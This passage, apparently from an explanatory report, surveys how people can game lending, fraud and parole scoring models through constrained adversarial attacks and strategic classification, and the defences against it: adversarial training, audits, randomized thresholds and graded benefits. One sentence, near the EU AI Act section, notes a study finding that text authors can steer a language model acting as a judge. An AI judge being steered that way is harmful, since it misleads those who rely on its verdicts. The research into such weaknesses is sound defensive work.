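A lender choosing by ordinary accuracy would pick TabTransformer and reject STG, which was by far the hardest to fool. Adversarial training greatly improved two of the models' resistance to attack but cut STG's ordinary accuracy to 15.6 percent. Simonetto and colleagues also found that, without adversarial training, a model's resistance to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict its resistance to attacks that follow them.

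In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the rules by running the same attack on the same neural network with the same limit, changing only how they handled impossible records. The table shows the average number of valid records that reversed a decision.

| Dataset | Rules checked only at the end | Records repaired during the attack | Records repaired and fixed inputs frozen |
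|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

For the loans, the main repair was the instalment formula used above. About one decision in ten was reversible in the test set of about 26,800 loans, but a lender that only filtered out invalid records would conclude that almost nobody could cross the decision boundary.

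For loans, freezing the credit-bureau inputs increased the number of reversed decisions that broke no rules. The attack reversed about 2,830 decisions whether or not it could alter those inputs, but when it could, about a quarter of the results broke some other rule. Freezing the inputs prevented this. For online payments, freezing removed nearly all the successes because, according to Zeng and colleagues, the model relied mostly on inputs that a fraudster can't alter.

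The loan model was weak even before the attack. Zeng and colleagues score how well a model ranks bad loans above good ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.20. Their network scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 under it. A better model might rely on different inputs and be easier or harder to manipulate.

Invalid records can make a model look more or less vulnerable than it is. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a model built from decision trees on 1,000 records of network traffic. An attack that ignored the rules for valid records changed 81.8 percent of the predictions, partly by putting values as high as 247,739 in columns that allow only 0 or 1. After a discount for unrealistic records, the figure was 0.12 percent. A version of the same attack that obeyed the rules changed 42.9 percent of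 the predictions, and an attack designed for tabular data changed 89.2 percent.

Silva and colleagues combine such results into a score from 0 to 100. With suitable attacks, the model's average score across them was 65, which they label "robust", but its score against the strongest attack was 13, which they label "not robust". The average includes an attack that never changed a prediction. The lower score is the better guide to manipulation, because someone who wants a different decision needs only one method that works.

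### Which model is safest?

Rankings of models by robustness depend heavily on which altered records the test counts. Zeng and colleagues compared a neural network, XGBoost and a combination of several models, using an attack that needs only the models' outputs. On online payment data, the neural network was the most robust and XGBoost the least when they counted every altered record. When they removed the invalid records, the two swapped places. On loan data, removing the invalid records changed the most robust model from XGBoost to the combined model.

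Neither ranking shows which model would best resist a careful fraudster. Finding out would require an attack that repairs records as it changes them, and Zeng and colleagues didn't run one on XGBoost, although lenders commonly use models of this type.

Which type of model is more robust also depends on the dataset. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training examples, resisted a constrained attack better than a neural network on phishing and bank-marketing data, but the neural network was more robust on census income data. A lender or a court therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a robust type of model and has to test its own model on its own data.

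### Does adversarial training work?

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested such attacks on models for peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend to each other through a website. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a type of neural network first developed for text). The attacks could change only inputs such as income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances and the purpose of the loan. The table shows the percentage of defaulting loans that the transformer caught. The "fixed-step" attack (FGSM) moves each permitted number by the same amount towards approval.

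| Training | No attack | Fixed-step attack | Boundary-seeking attack | Random extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| With fixed-step attacks | 68.4 | 94.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| With boundary-seeking attacks | 72.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| With a mixture | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

The mixture looks best, and the researchers found the same broad pattern in loans from another company, Prosper. But the second row shows a problem. After training with fixed-step attacks, the model caught 94 percent of defaulters who altered their records to look safer, but only 68 percent of those who left them alone. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model had learned to recognise the fixed shift. The attacks altered only loans that later defaulted, so the model could use the shift to identify them. In real life, many people who repay their loans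 also exaggerate their incomes.

After the same training, the logistic regression caught 71.0 percent of defaulters without an attack and 86.8 percent with one. An attack on the model under test could not have raised this figure, because every step would make approval more likely. The altered records must have come from an attack on a different model, presumably the one without adversarial training. The gains therefore show how well the new model handles attacks designed for the old one, and an applicant who studied the new model might do much better.

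FraudBench provides somewhat stronger support because its gains appear when the attack can't change fixed inputs and contradictions between inputs are repaired. Adversarial training raised the ranking score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments. Capping extreme values before scoring, a common safeguard, didn't help. This isn't surprising, since the cap affected only values more than three standard deviations from the average, while the attack moved each input by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

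### Tests on recidivism data

Several researchers have attacked models trained on the public COMPAS records, but their results give little evidence about the effect of lying on the questionnaire. The attacks by He and colleagues mostly changed numbers such as age and prior offences, which a defendant can't alter. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) treats the number of prior crimes as the only changeable input for COMPAS. That can make sense in a study of recourse, because a person might avoid further offences, but it can't show what a false answer would do.

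ProPublica's public COMPAS files leave out the inputs that most need testing. They have about 50 columns on each defendant's background, criminal record, time in custody and COMPAS scores. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they lack several factors that COMPAS's developer says it uses, including the scales for drug problems and for work and education. Those scales contain most of the answers that a defendant could falsify.

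Because of clerical mistakes, the files match about 4 percent of people's scores to the wrong criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) adds that some people had several COMPAS screening dates, though ProPublica seems to have used only one for each person, and that some criminal history may be missing.

A useful test would need the completed questionnaires and a record of who supplied each answer. The agencies that use COMPAS could run the test without publishing anybody's answers.

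### What the tests leave out

An attack shows that changing an input would reverse a decision, but not that anyone would want to change it. The 80-year-old had no reason to make himself look like a high-risk teenager. A hostile official might want to raise his score, but would be unlikely to do it by changing his age to 18.

The tests also depend on the researchers' assumptions about which inputs lenders check. Niewzwaag and colleagues let applicants change their card balances. Zeng and colleagues assume applicants can't change credit-bureau records, where lenders usually find those balances. A lender that asks for payslips could also prevent applicants from changing their stated income, but neither study tests this. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully capture borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

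The tests also do not distinguish false answers from true ones. FraudBench lets a borrower change the size and length of the loan. A borrower who asks for less money has not lied and may well be more likely to repay. If such a change reverses the decision, it counts as a successful attack, although it could be a good outcome for the lender.

Many of the attacks use the model's internal numbers, which applicants rarely have. Some need only its outputs, but an applicant who can't keep submitting trial records (see the section on secrecy) may not be able to carry those out either.

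### An audit of unverified answers

Greene and colleagues recommend that designers of criminal justice tools regularly assess how easily people could manipulate them, and whether some groups would do so differently from others. An agency could start by asking what share of its decisions could be reversed, in each direction, by changing only the unverified answers.

The agency first marks every input as fixed, verified or unverified, and notes who supplies it. Then it takes the people it has actually scored, leaves their fixed and verified inputs alone, and tries every consistent combination of the unverified ones. It reports two figures:

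- Downward exposure is the share of high-risk people whom different unverified answers would make low risk.
- Upward exposure is the share of low-risk people whom different unverified answers would make high risk.

A points table needs only two calculations per person, one with all the unverified points removed and one with all of them added. The results for the invented parole score, counting possible records as before, are as follows.

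| Who changes the inputs | High-risk records that could become low | Low-risk records that could become high |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoner (three answers) | 75 of 107 | 69 of 85 |
| The official (disciplinary rating) | 25 of 107 | 25 of 85 |
| Someone who controls all four | 91 of 107 | 85 of 85 |

Anyone who fills in the whole form could give any low-risk prisoner a high-risk score. A parole board that guarded only against prisoners lying would miss this, because few prisoners would try to raise their own scores.

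The audit also measures how much verifying answers would reduce manipulation. If the prison verified employment, the number of high-risk records that a prisoner could reverse would fall from 75 to 51. Verifying a second answer as well would cut it to 25, and verifying all three would cut it to zero. The agency could compare these reductions with the cost of the phone calls. In a real prison, the most useful check would depend on which answers are common among prisoners near the threshold.

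Even without testing, the points tables of some real tools partly show how far chosen answers can change a rating. In Indiana's pretrial tool, criminal history contributes at most 4 points, and a "high" rating starts at 6. If the assessor accepts every other answer without checking, any defendant rated high could have avoided that rating by giving favourable answers.

The exposure figures are an upper limit on the effect of false answers and don't measure how many people lie. An agency should report them separately for different groups, since in a given tool false answers may lower a high rating for older people but not for young men.

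The audit works for inputs with a known list of possible answers, which free text lacks. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also found in *JevBreak* that whoever writes a text can steer a language model that judges it.

### The legal duty in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, such as adversarial examples. The Act does not set a minimum score or prescribe a particular test.

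The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes scoring people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. It also includes law-enforcement tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. A simple points table drawn up by hand may not count as an AI system, even if it is just as easy to manipulate.

It is also unclear how far Article 15 covers this manipulation. It refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That description fits a hacker better than an applicant who overstates income on the lender's own form, and it hardly fits an official whose job is to enter the data.

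The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to put the rules into practice. Work on those standards is continuing, so developers don't yet know which robustness tests the standards will recommend.

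## Scoring rules designed for people who respond to them

A designer can choose a scoring rule that still gives the right decisions after people change their answers in response to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a mathematical model that most later research on the subject builds on. Its first example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts counting books when it admits pupils, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

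### The model and its main result

The designer moves first and publishes a rule f. Each person, whose true record is x, then reports whichever record leaves them best off:

Δ(x) = the record z with the highest value of βf(z) − c(x, z)

As before, f(z) is 1 for a favourable decision, β is what that decision is worth to the person, and c(x, z) is the cost of the change. The designer knows that people will do this, and picks the rule that maximises

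P[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

where h(x) is the decision that the true record deserves. An ordinary model maximises P[f(x) = h(x)] instead, which is only the right target if nobody responds.

The main result covers costs that work like prices. In the simplest case, every record has a price. Moving to a more expensive record costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. People who want the favourable decision will choose the cheapest record that gets it, so that record's price determines who crosses the boundary. The designer can therefore accept every record at or above that price without losing accuracy, and only has to choose the minimum price. To choose it, the designer can try different values on past cases and count the mistakes that would remain after everyone had responded. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough past cases, this method comes as close as the designer likes to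 the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people who respond. That accuracy may still be poor if a record's price has little to do with the person's risk.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the assumption about costs as unrealistic, because it implies that, for any two records, changing one into the other has no cost in at least one direction. In the invented parole score, one prisoner might admit being unemployed and deny having friends with arrest records, while another does the reverse. Under the assumption, at least one of them could switch to the other's answers at no cost, although each switch involves a lie.

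Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general cost functions, so no known method is fast on every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the spammers' responses from assumed costs.

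### A stricter threshold

Suppose that release is worth 5 units to every prisoner, that each faked point brings 2 units of trouble and risk, and that prisoners can lower their scores by any whole number of points. There are 60 prisoners, ten at each honest score from 5 to 10. The 30 whose honest scores are 7 or lower deserve a low-risk rating, and the other 30 don't.

With the usual threshold of 8, prisoners with 8 points spend 2 units to get down to 7, and those with 9 points spend 4. Prisoners with 10 points would have to spend 6, which is more than release is worth, so they keep their score. A designer who expects this can lower the threshold to 6, so that only prisoners with 5 points or fewer count as low risk. Prisoners with 8 points would then have to spend 6 units to fake a three-point drop, so they no longer try.

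| High risk starts at | Undeserving prisoners rated low risk | What deserving prisoners must pay | Average over all 30 deserving prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 20 (honest scores 8 and 9) | Nothing | 0 |
| 7 points | 10 (honest score 8) | 2 units at 7 points | 0.67 |
| 6 points | 0 | 2 units at 6 points, 4 at 7 | 2 |

Every decision is correct at the lowest threshold, but only because prisoners with honest scores of 6 and 7 lie. There are still 20 liars after the change, now prisoners who deserve release rather than those who don't. This may be tolerable when the response is lawful, as when parents buy books, but on a parole questionnaire it would mean that a prisoner with 7 points who refuses to lie stays in prison.

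The last column of the table is what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the social burden:

social burden = E[min c(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1]

This burden is the least effort or money that people with y = 1, those who would repay the loan or stay out of trouble, must spend on average to cross the threshold. Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off in the table is general, provided that records predicting better outcomes are always harder to reach. If a rule is more accurate after people respond than the rule that would be best if nobody responded, it also imposes a higher burden. They conclude that institutions should usually choose a threshold somewhere between the two extremes. They also suggest tightening it gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a rule. For example, self-published romance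 authors swapped tips in private chat groups on how to get Amazon's algorithms to recommend their books.

### When lying costs some people more

Milli and colleagues show that a stricter threshold can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose that deserving people in two groups have the same scores, but changing a record costs the second group κ times as much. The gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the first group's burden, so it grows as the threshold gets stricter. If faking a point cost the second group 4 units instead of 2, the gap in the example would be 0.67 units at a threshold of 7 and 2 units at the stricter threshold of 6.

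A gap can also appear when costs are equal, if deserving people in one group tend to have worse scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed, without measuring it, that raising a score by one point cost everyone the same, and calculated that a stricter threshold would increase the burden on black borrowers more than on white borrowers.

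*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines which mistakes remain when faking costs some groups more than others but the designer must use the same rule for everyone. Suppose each faked point costs 2 units for half the prisoners, group A, and 4 units for the rest, group B. If release is worth 5 units, members of group A will fake up to two points, while members of group B will fake only one. A threshold of 6 gets every decision in group A right, but it denies release to deserving members of group B with 7 points, because faking the two points they need would cost them 8 units. Raising the threshold to 7 fixes this and gets every decision in group B right, but it also releases undeserving members of group A with 8 points.

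Hu and colleagues prove that in their model, apart from special cases in which one rule suits everybody, any sensible rule wrongly admits some people who can change their records easily, wrongly excludes some who can't, or does both. It never makes the opposite mistakes. The errors therefore favor the group that can game the rule more easily.

The members of group B with 7 points also show why the choice of measure matters. Social burden counts the 8 units of effort they would need to meet the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make, which is zero here because these prisoners give up. By that measure, a threshold could seem to impose little burden because the people it wrongly rejects find it too hard to meet and don't try.

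Hu and colleagues prove that making changes cheaper for the disadvantaged group, as when a university pays for poorer applicants' test preparation, can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the designer starts with a threshold of 7, and a subsidy then lowers group B's cost from 4 units per point to 2. Both groups now respond alike, so the designer can get every decision right by moving the threshold to 6. In group B, people with 7 points used to pay 4 units to change one point and now pay 4 units to change two, while people with 6 points used to pay nothing and now pay 2. In group A, people with 6 or 7 points pay 2 units more than before, and people with 8 points lose their release. The designer makes fewer mistakes, but no applicant in either group gains. The harm comes from the stricter threshold, so a designer who offered the subsidy and left the threshold at 7 would avoid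 it.

### Dropping or down-weighting unverified answers

The simplest alternative to a stricter threshold is to stop scoring answers that nobody checks. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, prove that if people can lie without effort or penalty, nobody checks their answers and the scoring rule involves no randomness, the only scores that never reward a lie are those that ignore self-reported answers.

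The drawbacks are the same as for a score that uses only fixed inputs. Predictions may get worse, and honest people get no credit for their favourable answers.

Giving the answers less weight is a compromise. In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, halving the weight of the input that shifts the score most for the effort halves the width of the band in which people change anything, unless another input then becomes the best one to fake. This defence has the best evidence from real behaviour, because the strategy-robust formula in the Kenyan phone experiment worked in the same way and lost less accuracy than the standard formula when disclosed.

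### Random audits

An agency that checks some of the answers can keep using them. Estornell and colleagues work out how many checks it needs. Set the value of a favourable decision at 1, and suppose that a liar who gets caught loses the decision and also pays a fine of c. If the chance of an audit is p, a successful lie gains the liar on average

1 − (1 + c)p

With no fine, the expected gain from lying is positive unless the agency audits everyone who might be lying. If the fine is three times the benefit, auditing a quarter of them is enough to eliminate that gain.

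The agency can save effort by not checking people who had nothing to gain from lying. Estornell and colleagues call a report suspicious if it gets the favourable decision and the person's official records alone would not have guaranteed it. In the invented parole score, 69 of the 85 low-risk records are suspicious. The other 16 belong to prisoners aged 25 or over with a clean disciplinary rating and at most one arrest, who would be rated low risk whatever they said.

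The best policy is then to pick at random among the suspicious reports, with the same chance for each. When lying costs nothing apart from the risk of an audit, every lie that crosses the threshold is worth the same, and a liar would choose whichever one the agency audited least. An agency that concentrated on the reports it found most doubtful would make the others safer to fake. (Some reports are plainly impossible, and the agency should audit those every time.)

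This guarantee covers only a person who expects everyone else to be honest. Suppose there are 80 suspicious reports, one of them a lie, and the agency can audit 20. The chance of an audit is 25 percent, and with the threefold fine the liar gains nothing on average. If another 80 people lie their way across the threshold, 160 suspicious reports share the same 20 audits. The chance falls to 12.5 percent, and each lie gains half the value of the decision on average. So an audit budget large enough to deter lying when everyone else is honest may be too small once lying is common.

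Estornell and colleagues also show that finding the best policy can be very hard when the links between inputs are complicated, and that checking whether it would remove every incentive to lie can be harder still. For a weighted sum, the calculation is manageable if the inputs follow a simple enough distribution. The problem is harder when benefits are scarce, such as homes that go to the k highest-ranked applicants. Catching one liar then gives the home to somebody else, so each person's gain from lying depends on everyone's reports. Auditing the k winners at random is still a reasonable policy, and with the threefold fine it removes the incentive to lie if the agency can check a quarter of them.

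Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the designer jointly choose the weights and a separate audit rate for each input. In their example, a loan applicant needs one more point. Approval is worth 1 unit, and an applicant who is caught lying loses the approval and faces a further penalty of 1 unit, which leaves them 2 units worse off than if the lie had succeeded. The table therefore adds 2 times the chance of detection to the direct cost of each lie.

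| Way to gain the point | No checks | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An applicant who lies about assets when the chance of detection is 5 percent will earn the credential instead when it is 40 percent. Fewer checks could also work. Lying about assets saves the applicant 0.4 units compared with earning the credential, so a 20 percent chance of losing 2 units cancels the advantage. For income, 15 percent is enough. But the lender has to check both, because an applicant who can't safely overstate assets will try overstating income next. Once audits make both lies unprofitable, the lender can weight income and assets by their predictive value.

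Audits don't always lead people who would have lied to improve instead. Applicants who can no longer lie will go without the loan if it isn't worth what they would have to do to gain the point honestly. Most of prisoner A's points come from age and past arrests, which A can't change, so an audit might mean that A stays in prison until a real job is available.

Too much auditing also does harm, since some audits wrongly accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of auditing is the lowest one that makes lying unprofitable. They also find a conflict of interest over penalties. A liar responds in the same way to a 20 percent chance of losing 2 units and a 4 percent chance of losing 10. An agency that ignores the harm of false accusations prefers the larger penalty because it requires fewer audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and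 more audits.

Some lying can remain even under the best policy. People differ in how much they would lose if caught, and the agency may not think it worth paying for enough audits to deter those with little to lose. An audit programme has therefore not necessarily failed if some people still lie after it starts.

Both studies' findings are theorems. Estornell and colleagues also assume that an audit always establishes the truth, which is reasonable for a payslip but much less so for an answer about last year's drug use.

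### Lotteries near the threshold

A fixed threshold treats some nearly identical people very differently, and their responses don't remove the problem. In the original example, a prisoner with 9 points pays 4 units and gets out, while a prisoner with 10 points gets nothing. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that every fixed threshold that separates people at all creates such a jump, in both the decisions and the costs, and that drawing the threshold at random can remove it. Their condition for fair decisions is

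|E[F(x₁)] − E[F(x₂)]| ≤ M × the distance between x₁ and x₂

where F is the random decision and M sets how fast a person's chances may change from one record to the next. Rules meet this condition if no small range of thresholds is too likely. The designer divides the possible thresholds into ranges, estimates the error rate for each, and uses a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to give the most accurate ranges as much probability as the cap allows.

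The effect of a random threshold on lying depends on when people learn which threshold was drawn. Suppose the parole board draws a threshold of 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. The table shows each prisoner's chance of a low-risk rating after everybody has responded.

| Honest score | Fixed threshold of 8 | Lottery, result announced before people answer | Lottery, result announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
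| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

If the board announces the result first, as Zuo and Khalili assume it does, prisoners lie just as they would under a fixed threshold. Chances fall more gently from one score to the next, but with ten prisoners at each score the board still expects 20 wrong ratings.

If the board announces the result of the draw afterwards, nobody lies. Each faked point now adds at most a one-in-three chance of a benefit worth 5 units. That is worth 1.67 units on average, less than the 2 units it takes to fake the point. The board expects about 7 wrong ratings instead of 20, and no deserving prisoner uses up any units by faking points. However, a third of the prisoners with 7 points are denied, purely by chance, a release they deserve. This would be hard to justify to them, and they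 would have to trust the board to run the draw fairly. The method also fails if faking is too easy. If each faked point took only 1 unit, lying would be worthwhile again.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) report the opposite result in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. In earlier theorems that they build on, a designer who learns from a long series of people does better by revealing each randomly drawn rule before the person responds. The two results don't conflict, because people in that model lose nothing by switching between the records within their reach, so a smaller gain per lie doesn't discourage them. Whether to announce a draw early therefore depends on whether people lose something by lying.

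### Graded consequences

An agency can get the same effect without a lottery by replacing one large benefit with several small ones. Suppose that a prisoner with 5 points or fewer gets the full 5 units, perhaps as an earlier release date or lighter supervision, and that each further point takes away 1 unit until nothing is left at 10 points. Faking a point now gains 1 unit and costs 2, so nobody does it. In general, lying doesn't pay if

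benefit(s − k) − benefit(s) ≤ cost of faking k points

for every score s and every number of points k. With the figures in the example, spreading the benefit evenly over three points would be enough.

This follows directly from the model. Zuo and Khalili's theorem is the nearest formal result, since half a benefit has the same average value as a 50 percent chance of the whole benefit. Real behaviour gives some indirect support. The bank's loan officers tried hardest just short of the cutoff, where one step was worth most to them, and Georgian welfare scores bunched just below the largest drop in payments. But nobody in either case replaced a large step with smaller ones and measured the effect on lying.

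Grading can make things worse when lying is very easy. Under a threshold of 8, a prisoner with 6 or 7 points has no reason to lie. That prisoner would lie under the graded scheme if faking a point took only half a unit of effort. The agency would then have liars at nearly every score instead of a group near the threshold, and no bunching at any one score to help detect them.

Some consequences also can't be graded. A lender can charge a slightly higher interest rate, and a probation office can ask for one more visit a month, but a court must either release a defendant before trial or detain them. Grading also gives people who deserve the full benefit less than they would get under the threshold. An honest prisoner with 7 points, for example, gets 3 units instead of 5.

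### Human override

None of these models includes a person who can overrule the score, although many real systems do. The effect of adding one depends on what the reviewer knows. Suppose a reviewer overturns 30 percent of low-risk ratings more or less at random. A low-risk rating is then worth 3.5 units instead of 5, so prisoners with 9 points, who must give up 4 units to get one, no longer gain by lying. Prisoners with 8 points still lie, and 30 percent of the deserving prisoners lose their release. A reviewer who can recognise false answers does much better, but this amounts to an audit and requires the same evidence.

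An override is more useful for correcting the score's other mistakes. Louisiana's parole board released Alonzo Allen after hearing what he had done since his arrest, which his score left out. An override may also reduce one motive for manipulation. The bank's loan officers couldn't overrule a rejection, so they could get the loan approved only by changing the figures. If they could have approved it openly, with written reasons, the bank would have had a record to check. But with the same bonus, they might have approved too many loans.

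The reviewer's opinion is also an unverified input that an official controls, like the evaluator's tick on Glenn Rodríguez's form. None of the studies of strategic classification above measures how overrides affect manipulation.

### Do people respond as the models assume?

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule, knows how much effort or money each change would take, and makes the change with the greatest net benefit. The Kenyan experiment suggests that this assumption is too strong, because even participants who could see the formula changed their behaviour in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

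Mistakes like these matter because a strict threshold is right only if people lie. Suppose that only a share q of the prisoners who would gain from lying do it. In the example, the only mistakes with a threshold of 8 are then the 20q undeserving prisoners who get out, while the only mistakes with a threshold of 6 are the 20(1 − q) deserving prisoners who stay in. The stricter threshold, 6, makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of these prisoners lie, so an agency that doesn't know how common lying is can't tell which threshold is more accurate.

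In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call the mistake of guarding against lies that nobody tells "over-defense". Drawing on psychology research, they argue that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against their own expectations and misjudge probabilities. If a cost of 2 units feels like 4, a prisoner with 7 points won't fake two points, and a threshold of 6 wrongly keeps that prisoner inside. The opposite mistake, "under-defense", occurs when people change their records more than a rational person would. For example, under the lottery announced afterwards, a prisoner with 9 points who believed a 33 percent chance of success was 45 percent would expect to gain 2.25 units from a faked point that costs 2.

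Lv and colleagues prove that a rule designed for rational people loses accuracy if enough people depart from rationality in these ways, and they train models that allow for these departures. Their experiments, some of which use real datasets, simulate people's responses with formulas based on this psychology. The experiments therefore show that a designer who has the right formula can use it, but they don't test whether real applicants follow it.

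People may also copy each other instead of working out their own best answer. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), Lv, Mao and colleagues study people who make their records resemble those of similar people who have already succeeded. They prove that models in which each person responds separately to the rule cannot describe this copying, because what one person does depends on which successful records that person can see. Promising to treat similar people alike can encourage copying, since anyone who resembles a successful applicant then has a claim to the same result. The paper's experiments also use simulated responses. The nearly identical questionnaires in Colombia look like real copying, although officials or interviewers, rather than families, may have done it.

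Someone who copies a whole record may change more answers than necessary. A prisoner with 8 points who copies a friend with 4 will end up well below the threshold, so a designer who expects everyone to stop exactly at the threshold will misjudge who is lying.

Designers also have to learn a good rule from past cases, and people's responses can make this much harder. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a collection of rules in which the right one is easy to learn if nobody responds. Each rule accepts a few isolated points on a line, and no two rules accept the same point, so a single accepted case identifies the rule. If everyone can move a short distance, people near an accepted point can step onto it, so different rules accept many of the same people, in every possible combination. Filmus and colleagues prove that for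 some collections of this kind, no number of past cases is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal choice.

The same study proves that the problem disappears if both the rules and the possible changes can be described using only ordinary arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers points tables, decision trees and common neural networks, combined with most common distance measures. The first theorem is therefore of little concern to a parole board that uses a points table.

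A designer who learns a rule while using it faces a different problem, because people have already altered their records to suit the current rule. One of Hutton and colleagues' algorithms occasionally gives the next person a favourable decision whatever their record, so that person has no reason to alter it and the designer sees an honest record. Another of their algorithms, choosing among 1,000 rules over 10,000 people, is expected to make at most about 260 more mistakes than the best single rule. The previous theorem gave a limit of about 2,000, and both figures leave out constant factors. A lender could approve a few random applicants to get honest records, but a parole board would struggle to defend releasing prisoners for this reason.

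Finally, the cost of gaming may depend on earlier rules. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Similarly, a parole score that rewarded letters from employers might create a trade in false letters. If this cut the cost of a faked point from 2 units to 1, prisoners with 8 and 9 points could again cross a threshold of 6, and the board would be back to 20 wrong ratings.

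Alhanouti and colleagues design a scoring rule for two rounds of applicants. Their choice of first-round weights accounts for the uncertain effect those weights have on how hard gaming will be in the second round. Their rule did somewhat worse in the first round than one that ignored this effect, but better over both rounds, partly because it made later gaming harder. They tested the method on invented data and on simulated applicants built from real college admission statistics and costs.
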